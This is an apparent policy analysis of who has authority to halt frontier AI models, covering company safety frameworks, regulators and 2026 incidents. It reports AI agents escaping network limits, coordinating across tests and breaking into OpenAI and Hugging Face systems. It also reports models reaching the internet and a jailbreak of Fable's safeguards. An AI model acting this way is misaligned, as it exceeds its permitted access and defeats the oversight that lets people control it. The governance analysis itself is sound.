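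**Liability for a wrong stop.** If experts had to pay for the sales lost during an unnecessary hold, they would almost never order one. British law protects the Bank of England from damages claims over its work on financial stability, except in cases of bad faith and some human rights claims. AI evaluators need similar protection when they act honestly and follow the procedure. The company can normally bear the loss from a short hold as a cost of developing something dangerous. If a public body stops a release without the finding its rules require, that body, not the individual evaluator, should compensate the company.

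### Objections

Experts who lean towards caution may use the power too often. Limiting the number of holds would help. Four two-week holds in a year would cost the invented company about $31 million, and its board could decide whether to accept that. But the experts might use up their holds before they most need one, so they should be able to ask the board for more. Publishing what each hold found would also show whether the experts were stopping releases on weak evidence, which the share of holds that turned out to be unnecessary would not show.

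Politicians may try to control any body that can stop a valuable product, for example by appointing people who will never use the power. The American health laws show how strongly politicians can react when an order affects most voters. Fixed terms and narrow, published criteria make interference more difficult and easier to notice. But these safeguards will not keep politics out of a decision worth billions of dollars, and a company with influential friends may get the law changed after the first expensive hold. An advisory body also faces political pressure, but there is less to gain by controlling it.

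A more practical worry is that companies may show less to evaluators who can stop a release. But giving up the power would not guarantee access, as UK AISI's reported difficulty with Anthropic suggests. The rules could make a refusal to provide agreed access grounds for a hold in itself. Evaluators would also need the right to inspect records, because a company could formally grant access and still leave out the most worrying tests. Starliner shows that a customer may know little about a product even when it can refuse to use it. Another option is to have one team work closely with developers and a different one decide whether to order a hold. Developers would soon realize that the two teams talk to each other, so this would only reduce the problem.

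The remaining objection is that nobody elected the experts. A two-week hold gives them much less power than a permanent veto, especially if an accountable authority can lift it at any time. But when two companies are racing to release similar models, experts who delay one of them may in effect choose the winner. A public body with this power should therefore answer to a legislature for how it uses the power, and courts should be able to check that the body has stayed within its rules.

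## Who can stop a model inside an AI company

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published rules for handling dangerous models. Their technical staff assess models and advise on them, but the published rules don't clearly let those staff stop a release that senior management wants. In a hard case, the outcome depends on who can overrule management, how soon findings reach the company's leaders and whether anyone outside the company can object.

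### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) assigns a Safety Advisory Group to review the evidence. The group judges how much risk remains after a model's safeguards are in place and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework.

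OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The chief executive can decline to reappoint an adviser who annoys him. The outside members of the Bank of England's committee have longer terms, of three years. Above the chief executive, a safety committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse those decisions and so stop a release, but it gets much of its information from the executives whose decisions it is reviewing.

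In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the advisory group has no formal authority but may have a lot of real authority if the chief executive usually follows its advice. To find out, an outsider would need to know how often the group advised against something and what happened next.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the old version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest danger level. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of press coverage, reports that in August the company also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups.

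OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. Reviewing internal use is an improvement, since outsiders can rarely see it. But the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so the group may not see every case.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It makes one OpenAI company responsible in the United States and another, in Ireland, responsible in the EU, so a European regulator knows which company to pursue. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks in the EU. The document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on a release.

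Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had reached version 3.3 by May, according to the company's public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). An earlier version committed the company to stop training a model that crossed a set threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in February, partly because an executive thought it made no sense for the company to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, though a chief executive would have that freedom without any policy.

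The main check on Anthropic's management is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five people with no financial stake in the company. An early description, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explains that the trust can choose and remove some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects.

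According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. Requiring both approvals is sensible here because small additions can accumulate across releases. In other cases, the trust's strongest power is to replace directors, which would take too long to delay a release due next week.

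AI companies that write their own rules can also change them, as Anthropic did in 2024. It completed a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. The company disclosed the lapse and had a reasonable argument that rushing tests makes them worse. It did not have to persuade an outside rule-maker, although one might have accepted the same argument.

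Google DeepMind discloses the least about who decides. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets danger thresholds for its models. Once a model reaches one, the company can generally release it only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk. For thresholds concerning automated AI research and loss of human control, the same rule also covers high-risk uses inside Google but not further development, so nobody has to accept the risk before training continues.

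Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does not identify this governance function. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* names a Launch Review forum that approves model releases and a complementary council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, the parent company. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* names the two executives who chair another internal group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates research and projects. An outside critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticised the framework's governance section as thin and reliant on internal judgement. The criticism seems fair, since the section is a single paragraph.

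| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the risk | Safety Advisory Group | The company, with outside review of some reports | Staff, with outside experts as needed |
| Who decides on a release | Chief executive or a delegate | Management; also the board and trust if the case rests partly on marginal risk | Launch Review forum |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board; the trust indirectly, by replacing directors | The framework mentions escalation but names no body |
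| Can technical experts block a release? | No, they advise | No such right in the published log | Only if they sit on the forum and it lets them |

### From first signal to action in 2026

In the year's worst failure, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got past limits on their network access during training and testing between May and July. They exchanged messages between supposedly separate tests and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. After OpenAI removed the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. *Who Can Say No?* summarises a brief on the incident that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published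 on 21 September.

Nearly all of those two months went to assessment. An instant decision by an executive in July would have saved none of that time, and an engineer with the right to stop the tests in May wouldn't have known she had a reason to. A cruder rule might have helped, under which any test that produces unexplained outside traffic stops until somebody can explain the traffic. Most of these stops would probably be false alarms, but a test can often restart the same day, so they would do much less harm than false alarms that hold up a release.

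Anthropic had a similar problem with detection. It searched its own evaluation records only after OpenAI disclosed its accident. The search covered about 141,000 records, which is somewhat reassuring, and found three cases, later four, in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems from a test environment run by another company.

OpenAI brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to assess how the agents had behaved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR's review was meant to be brief and to answer specific questions, not to find the root cause. A short review can establish what the agents did, but it is less suited to explaining why a sign that engineers saw in May led to no action until July, which is mainly a question about people.

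OpenAI reacted much faster to its next warning. In early August it was testing an unreleased model, Astra, for skill at cyberattacks. After a few days of results, it concluded one night that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it announced this the next day, 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August it had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

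The standard of proof probably made this easier. Before the Challenger launch, engineers had to show that the shuttle was dangerous, whereas OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra was safe. A company that follows this standard will hold back some harmless models, but it will also avoid spending weeks arguing about whether a finding is certain.

In the next incident, on 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November statement. Training resumed on 1 October, so the halt must have begun on or around the day of the incident.

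| Warning | First sign | Understood | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' unauthorised traffic | May | July | Training pause after the July break-in |
| Astra's possible Critical cyber ability | Early August | 6 August | Published 7 August; pause of the largest planned run announced by 18 August |
| Model in training reaches the internet | 20 September | Apparently within about a day | 11-day halt, until 1 October |

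The improvement from two months to about a day is impressive, though most of these dates come from OpenAI. The company had also just learned what this kind of incident looked like and had another AI model monitoring for it. A new kind of warning might take as long to understand as the one in May. The UN panel similarly concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable systems.

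OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a research task within 35 seconds of an order, and the monitoring model can trigger it without waiting for a person, according to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If the system itself fails, the models it covers stop too. Stopping is the right default for an activity that can be restarted. Oddly, software can halt a training task on its own authority, while the company's human safety advisers can only recommend halting a release.

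The 35 seconds start when a person or the monitor gives the order. As in Kerr County, most of the delay may come before that. OpenAI's framework gave less priority to safety drills and more to continuous attempts to break its safeguards. Only a drill can show whether an executive would answer the phone at 3 a.m. and know what she was authorized to order, because those attempts test the software.

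OpenAI is also withholding a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it says it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This decision and the two training pauses show that a company can stop valuable work even when competitors may not. They do not show what happens when the safety advisers want to stop and the chief executive wants to continue.

Anthropic's delay is even harder to interpret. By December it had put off the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that cites TechCrunch. Anthropic said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. The delay may have been wise, but it doesn't show that a safety finding would lead Anthropic to postpone training.

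### What employees can do when they disagree

An OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the *Preparedness Framework* and ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches protects employees from retaliation and, since an update in early 2026, lets them make an informal inquiry first. These rights are useful, especially for junior staff, but they cover only breaches of the company's policy. An employee who thinks the policy itself accepts too much risk has no breach to report, though she can try to persuade her managers, speak in public or leave.

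Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger shares some of Coxon's fears but stayed at Anthropic. He has said publicly that the company does not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in line with human intentions. Resigning can attract more attention than an internal memo, but the worried expert is then no longer at the company to see the next warning sign.

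On 13 October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they had left over safety concerns. The committee immediately put their evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, described "disarray among the tech giants" over what rules were needed. He was announcing a new inquiry and had reason to make the disagreement sound dramatic, but the companies evidently did not offer MPs an agreed set of rules.

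Both groups of witnesses have limitations. The former employees chose to leave, so they are probably more worried than the average colleague, and they know less about models built since. The companies' representatives know the current models but are paid by the companies. The committee therefore has a sensible plan to keep the inquiry open and return to unanswered questions. It could learn most by asking both groups about the same decision, such as how to handle the May traffic report, and comparing their accounts with the company's records.

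### Evaluators inside the company

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction but thought the details needed work.

Employee-level access would let outside evaluators see much more than METR could in a short review after an accident. They could read internal messages, watch tests as they happened and ask why somebody had dismissed a result. But the OpenAI engineers who saw the traffic in May had employee access too. Outside evaluators would have an advantage mainly because they had no product to finish and could spend a week on something that looked unimportant. Their contracts would need to give them that time as well as access.

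Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision. *Who Can Say No?* objects that bank supervisors have three protections his plan omits. The bank cannot cut off their pay, they have known steps for escalating a concern, and as a last step they can order the bank to act, for example by raising more capital. An embedded evaluator could warn the company and perhaps publish her findings, but she could not stop a release. When the paper appeared, its authors knew of no AI laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

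The proposed alternative is a supervisor with the power to halt training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor directly. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the company's board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

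The paper proposes starting with a contract, since companies can sign one before any new law is passed. Banks in New York did something similar before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house, a shared institution for settling payments, inspected its members and could expel those that failed. An AI company might accept such a contract more readily if its competitors signed too, so the paper suggests that the powers over training and release take effect only once an agreed number of companies have joined. This is a good answer to companies' fear of losing a race, but it gives each of them a reason to wait for others to sign.

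A supervisor may also have power and not use it. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. The paper therefore proposes recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act as well as her orders. This is worth copying in AI oversight, because an evaluator who hopes to work for the company one day could otherwise avoid trouble by doing nothing.

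Companies and their critics still disagree about whether evaluators need the power to stop a model. Some people in the industry would rather improve the engineering inside companies and let independent evaluators ask questions, much as auditors do. OpenAI has moved part of the way towards binding limits. InfoCom reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed shared standards under which a company would have to prove its safeguards adequate each time its models were about to pass an agreed level of ability. They left open who would enforce the standards and what part governments would play, so an evaluator could judge the proof, but the proposal doesn't yet give anyone the job of rejecting it.

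### Testing "Who Can Say No?"

*Who Can Say No?* (by Rikard, Victor and Carl Rosenbacke and Martin McKee) asks every AI company to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people in the company can refuse to go ahead, and who is accountable if it does?
2. Which outsiders review that choice, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What will the company do once AI systems are developing new ones too quickly for people to review?

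Each answer must include a person's name, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. If the company has never used or tested one, it can say so. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have some interest in persuading companies to keep records. The requirements are still useful because anyone can apply them without waiting for a regulator.

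| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The chief executive, or a delegate nobody has named in advance | Board and trust in special cases | A forum and an unidentified "governance function" |
| Date | April 2025, with a rewrite under way from August 2026 | 26 May 2026 | 17 April 2026 |
| Number | 11-day halt; 35 seconds to stop a task | Six-week delay; four incidents found | No count of stops in the framework |
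| Stop | Used for training more than once in 2026 | A delay, but not in response to an incident | None described in the framework |

OpenAI does best, but its result shows a weakness in the test. It could answer the first question with "Sam Altman, since April 2025, 11 days, and we have done it", which contains all four elements, even though no safety expert in the company can stop anything. A company could score well on this question by giving every power to its chief executive, who may have the most to gain from a release. The second question is therefore the most important of the three.

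The dates are easy to supply but don't prove much. The most useful number is probably how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, since a company with good internal debate might rarely need to stop anything. But a company that wanted a better figure could encourage trivial challenges and accept them, so an auditor would have to read a sample of the challenges, as she would with an acceptance rate for safety recommendations.

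OpenAI's proposed measure of ability would not currently meet the requirement either. The company wants to base its limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

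For the third question, the paper proposes publishing how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a new generation every 120 days and its only review team needs 150 days for each one. The first review ends 150 days after the model is ready. Each later model has to wait for the team, so the delay grows by 30 days per generation. The fourth review ends 240 days after its model is ready, when the company has already finished the sixth generation.

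Hiring a second team would clear this queue, but each review would still end 30 days after the next generation was ready. The company would have to wait, make the reviews faster or accept that it was building on a model nobody had fully checked. The paper calls the accumulated unfinished work "review debt". It does not claim that checking must be faster than building, but it proposes that each company publish in advance what it must finish before taking the next step. That rule would be more useful than the two figures, because a company can shorten a review by asking fewer questions.

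An executive whose name is published may expect blame and choose whatever is easiest to defend, which might mean refusing a useful release or following a competitor's example. Under the proposal, she would be judged on the evidence she had and whether she answered warnings in writing, not on how things turned out. The names of those who challenged her would be kept from the public to protect junior staff.

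The paper's historical argument is less convincing. It lists 50 older safeguards, from referees to bank supervisors, and finds that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But it ranks them by how familiar they are. Rules that one company or guild adopted and soon abandoned are much less likely to be familiar, so we can't use the list to estimate how often a rule that starts this way becomes a lasting safeguard.

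A company could still publish its answers next week at little cost, and its board and customers could use even a poor answer to decide what to ask next. The power to stop a model is more fragile, because a company facing an order that would waste years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work to a country where the contract does not apply. The paper acknowledges this and concludes that lasting control over the most powerful systems will need licensing, compulsory reporting and penalties, which only governments can impose.

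## What public AI bodies can do today

Public bodies hold some of the powers that AI companies have not given their own experts. Britain has skilled evaluators, but they cannot stop a model. The European Union can restrict a model, but it depends on companies for much of what it knows. The US government used export rules to take two models off the market in June 2026, without an agreed standard for when to do so.

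| Function | United Kingdom | European Union | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | UK AISI, when companies give it access | AI Office and scientific panel, partly from companies' reports | CAISI, by agreement; tips from companies |
| Assess | UK AISI | AI Office, or experts it appoints | CAISI; the NSA director for models under the executive order |
| Warn | UK AISI, to ministers and the public | Scientific panel, to the AI Office | CAISI, to the rest of government |
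| Set the acceptable risk | Developers | Developers, within the AI Act's duties | Mostly developers; the NSA director sets the standard for covered models |
| Decide | Ministers, with no power made for frontier models | European Commission | Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Carry out | The company | The company, which risks a fine | The company, which risks penalties |

Developers still largely decide how much risk is acceptable in all three systems. Carrying out any order also falls to them, since only their engineers can switch off a hosted model.

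### Britain tests models by agreement

UK AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so a developer can refuse. If the institute finds a serious danger, it can tell the company and ministers, but it cannot delay the release while they consider the finding.

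The institute is also careful about giving advice in public. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing, found that people could still get round every system's safeguards, although its testers needed several hours to find a general method, up from minutes for the previous generation of models. But the report was not meant to recommend policy, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

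One argument for leaving the institute without the power to block products is credibility. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, from February 2025, Kyle renamed the institute and said its staff were scientists who weren't politicians and shouldn't be. Companies have less reason to fight the institute's findings in court if it can't block their products, and politicians have less reason to choose its staff for their views.

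The other argument is about access. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Companies that helped start it let it test their models for almost three years. The institute also had access to the top of government, because in May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. She told The Star that what kept her up at night was how slowly governments respond compared with the speed of the technology.

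The argument from access looked weaker in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting UK AISI test it first, although similar American organisations had access. This was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Kelly (2026) then relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that neither company would give the institute new models. The White House had reportedly asked them to wait for an American review.

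By October the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, though he did not list them all. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. But Narayan admitted he was "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when a country relies on someone else's technology.

A legal right to test would have let the institute insist on access if a company simply preferred not to cooperate. It would have helped much less against a request from the White House, because a company facing conflicting demands from two governments will probably obey the one that can shut it down. Mythos 5.1 also went only to vetted American organisations at first, so there was no British launch to delay. Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactic, suggested making transparency a condition of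 operating in Britain, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Britain could then threaten a company's existing business there, but it would have to be willing to lose the service if the company still refused.

### The letter to the prime minister

UK AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, gave the institute's best-known warning in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The letter is dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

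The warning that AI capabilities could outrun human control rests mainly on how much AI companies now use AI to build their next models. According to Inc. Russia's detailed summary of the letter, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, according to the same summary, the average researcher was managing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

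Such automation could be dangerous even if people stay involved. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems for some of the checking, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of AI systems. The letter also warned that public bodies may learn about companies' strongest models late, because companies use them internally for months before release. It added that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to their own risk limits.

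The directors acknowledged that much of this evidence came from the developers' own estimates, and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress. The conclusion that Andy Burnham read to MPs began "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", as quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. It included no probability, so he could not compare it with an action threshold. But waiting for firmer evidence is also risky. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the letter warned that signs of AI improving itself without human involvement might appear only once the process had begun.

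Burnham answered publicly within about a day. He had already telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to seek a G20 agreement. The agreement would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from bad actors. The institute would publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The government's Budget had also put £500 million into testing frontier AI, defending against AI-assisted attacks and protecting public services.

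None of these measures can stop a model. Inc. Russia describes the planned standards as voluntary, and Burnham asked the companies to cooperate. The government's cyber security bill would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but Downing Street describes it as covering essential services, data centres and IT providers. A company would not have to report a model's dangerous behaviour in a test just because it had built the model.

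The G20 leaders will not meet in Britain until November 2027, which Burnham said was too long to wait. By February 2026, UK AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling in under five months. At that rate, that length would grow more than fivefold in a year.

In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. She also asked how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could chair a public research agency while taking a lobbying job at Anthropic. Because AI experts are scarce, a government may have trouble finding any without ties to the companies. In a letter to a different committee that month, Narayan (2026) said only that ministers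 were keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

The warning may have needed an expert inside the Cabinet to be taken seriously. Burnham told MPs that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister at Cabinet level and was now "extremely relieved" that he had, because Narayan had raised everyone's understanding of the subject. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it reflected poorly on Burnham that he had taken so long. The letter also arrived days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham believed had used AI tools, and it might have had less effect without that attack.

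### How an EU alert can lead to a restriction

Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts send the AI Office a formal warning, called a "qualified alert". The panel must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for "systemic risk", the Act's category for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

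The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and include a contact at the company. "Reason to suspect" is a sensibly low standard of proof, since the panel cannot run tests inside a company. The alert allows the Commission, acting through the AI Office, to investigate after informing a board of member states' representatives, but it does not itself restrict anything. Article 90 sets no deadline for the Commission to act and does not require it to explain inaction, whereas the US transportation secretary must answer accident investigators.

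The Commission's powers then follow in order:

- Under Article 91, it can demand a company's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. It can do the same on behalf of the scientific panel if the panel gives good reasons.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk, especially after an alert. It can ask for access to the model and its source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.
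- Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

Before each step, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. The talks could produce a quick agreement when both sides want one, but a company that wants to launch first and settle later could also use them to gain time.

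Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting or withdrawing a model requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate, so the Commission could in principle act against a dangerous model before finishing an evaluation. But EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate, and a company would certainly ask a court why the harsher measure needed less evidence. The Commission would be safer with a written rule about when it would act early.

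Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request made under Articles 91 to 93, giving misleading information, or breaking the rules for general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

A company might pay even a large fine to keep a profitable model on sale. Suppose that withdrawing a model for six months would lose the company €2 billion and that it expects a fine of €600 million if it refuses. If it cared only about money, it would refuse. The Commission also can't impose a fine until the company has had a chance to respond to its preliminary findings. That is too late for an open-weight model, so the Commission has to know in advance that one will be published.

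The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the panel has sent an alert since then, because Article 90 does not require anyone to publish alerts. A withdrawal would be harder to hide, since customers would lose the model. Publishing the number of alerts each year, and how the Commission responded, would let people judge the system without revealing secrets about any model.

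### What the AI Office may never hear about

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the systemic-risk threshold, or after the developer knows that it will. This means the AI Office can learn that a powerful model exists before training ends. But the Office's power to restrict or withdraw a model concerns the European market and does not give it a clear way to halt a training run. A model that a company uses only for its own research may also fall outside the Act.

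The Act also requires developers of these models to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident by its consequences: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This leaves unclear whether a near miss counts. When OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026, nobody had been hurt and no critical infrastructure had failed. Even after the break-in at Hugging Face in July, people would argue about whether the harm to property was serious.

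A voluntary code of practice sets clearer deadlines for companies that sign it. They should report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, serious cybersecurity breaches within five and deaths within ten. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so even with a two-day deadline, the AI Office might not have received a report of the May traffic before OpenAI's audit in July.

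The Office can demand almost anything relevant, but it has to know what to ask for. It could ask every developer for a regular list of unexplained network connections, including those that turned out to be harmless. Someone would have to read the entries, most of them dull, but that would be better than learning about the next escape from the news.

### The American evaluator and the NSA director

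CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Associated Press (2026) reports that it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has a budget of about $10 million a year. UK AISI's budget is about eight times as large.

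Like its British counterpart, CAISI tests models by agreement with companies and concentrates on dangers to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It has no general power to block a release. Its new name suggests that the government now expects it to do more to promote the industry, though that need not affect any particular test. With $10 million, the centre will struggle to check companies that can spend far more on a single model, and it will often have to rely on what they tell it.

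An executive order gives a stronger role to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems. The director sets the standard for which models the order covers and applies it to particular models. The NSA knows a lot about cyberattacks, some of it secret, and giving both tasks to one office avoids slow disputes between two offices. But a company that believes its model falls outside the standard has to argue its case to the official who wrote it.

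The Red Book would not necessarily rule out one organisation doing both jobs, but it would call for a written assessment that separated the science from the policy, and an independent panel to review it. For the NSA, the panel could consist of outside scientists with security clearance. Without such a check, nobody outside the agency could tell whether the director had applied the standard consistently or had adjusted it to catch one company.

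### The restrictions of June 2026

The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how the US government acts when it has no procedure for the case. Both products use the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work, and released Fable, which has stronger safeguards, to the public in early June. Days later, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code that exploited them, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

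Gold reports that the Commerce Department's 12 June ban on foreign users also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California much like sending it abroad. Anthropic responded to the ban by switching off both models for everyone.

It is much less clear what technical work came before the order. Gold and ITPro both trace the finding to Amazon, but neither identifies a government body that tested it before 12 June. The Commerce Department had its own evaluators in CAISI, who would have been the obvious people to ask. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "over the past two weeks" to "analyze and approve" Fable, so at least some of the analysis took place after the order.

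Acting before review can be reasonable in an emergency if the authority submits its assessment for review soon afterwards, as the Red Book recommended. Review would have been especially useful here because Amazon was not a neutral source. It has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models to cloud customers, but it also builds competing models. These interests conflict with each other, and the finding was evidently real, but a regulator should not have to rely on a company in that position.

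The government had a serious argument. Experts cited by Gold believed Mythos could exploit software flaws at an unprecedented pace, and Anthropic itself had considered it too dangerous for general release. If a simple trick could turn Fable into Mythos, Anthropic had in effect released Mythos to everyone. The government could also expect to restore access within weeks if the danger turned out to be small, whereas nobody could undo a successful attack on a hospital or a bank.

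Anthropic replied that Amazon's work had not used any ability unique to Mythos, since most of its models could repeat the demonstration. If that was right, withdrawing Fable did little to protect anyone, because an attacker could use an older model.

Both sides could be partly right. Older models can repeat Amazon's demonstration, which shows that the demonstration was not very dangerous, but the method might still unlock more dangerous abilities on a harder target. An evaluator could have tested this by using the method on increasingly difficult tasks and comparing Fable's results with those of unrestricted Mythos and of older models. The case for withdrawal would be weak if Fable stayed close to the older models, and the government would have been right to act if Fable came close to Mythos. An evaluator with access to the models could have settled the question in perhaps a few days, without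 a new theory of AI risk.

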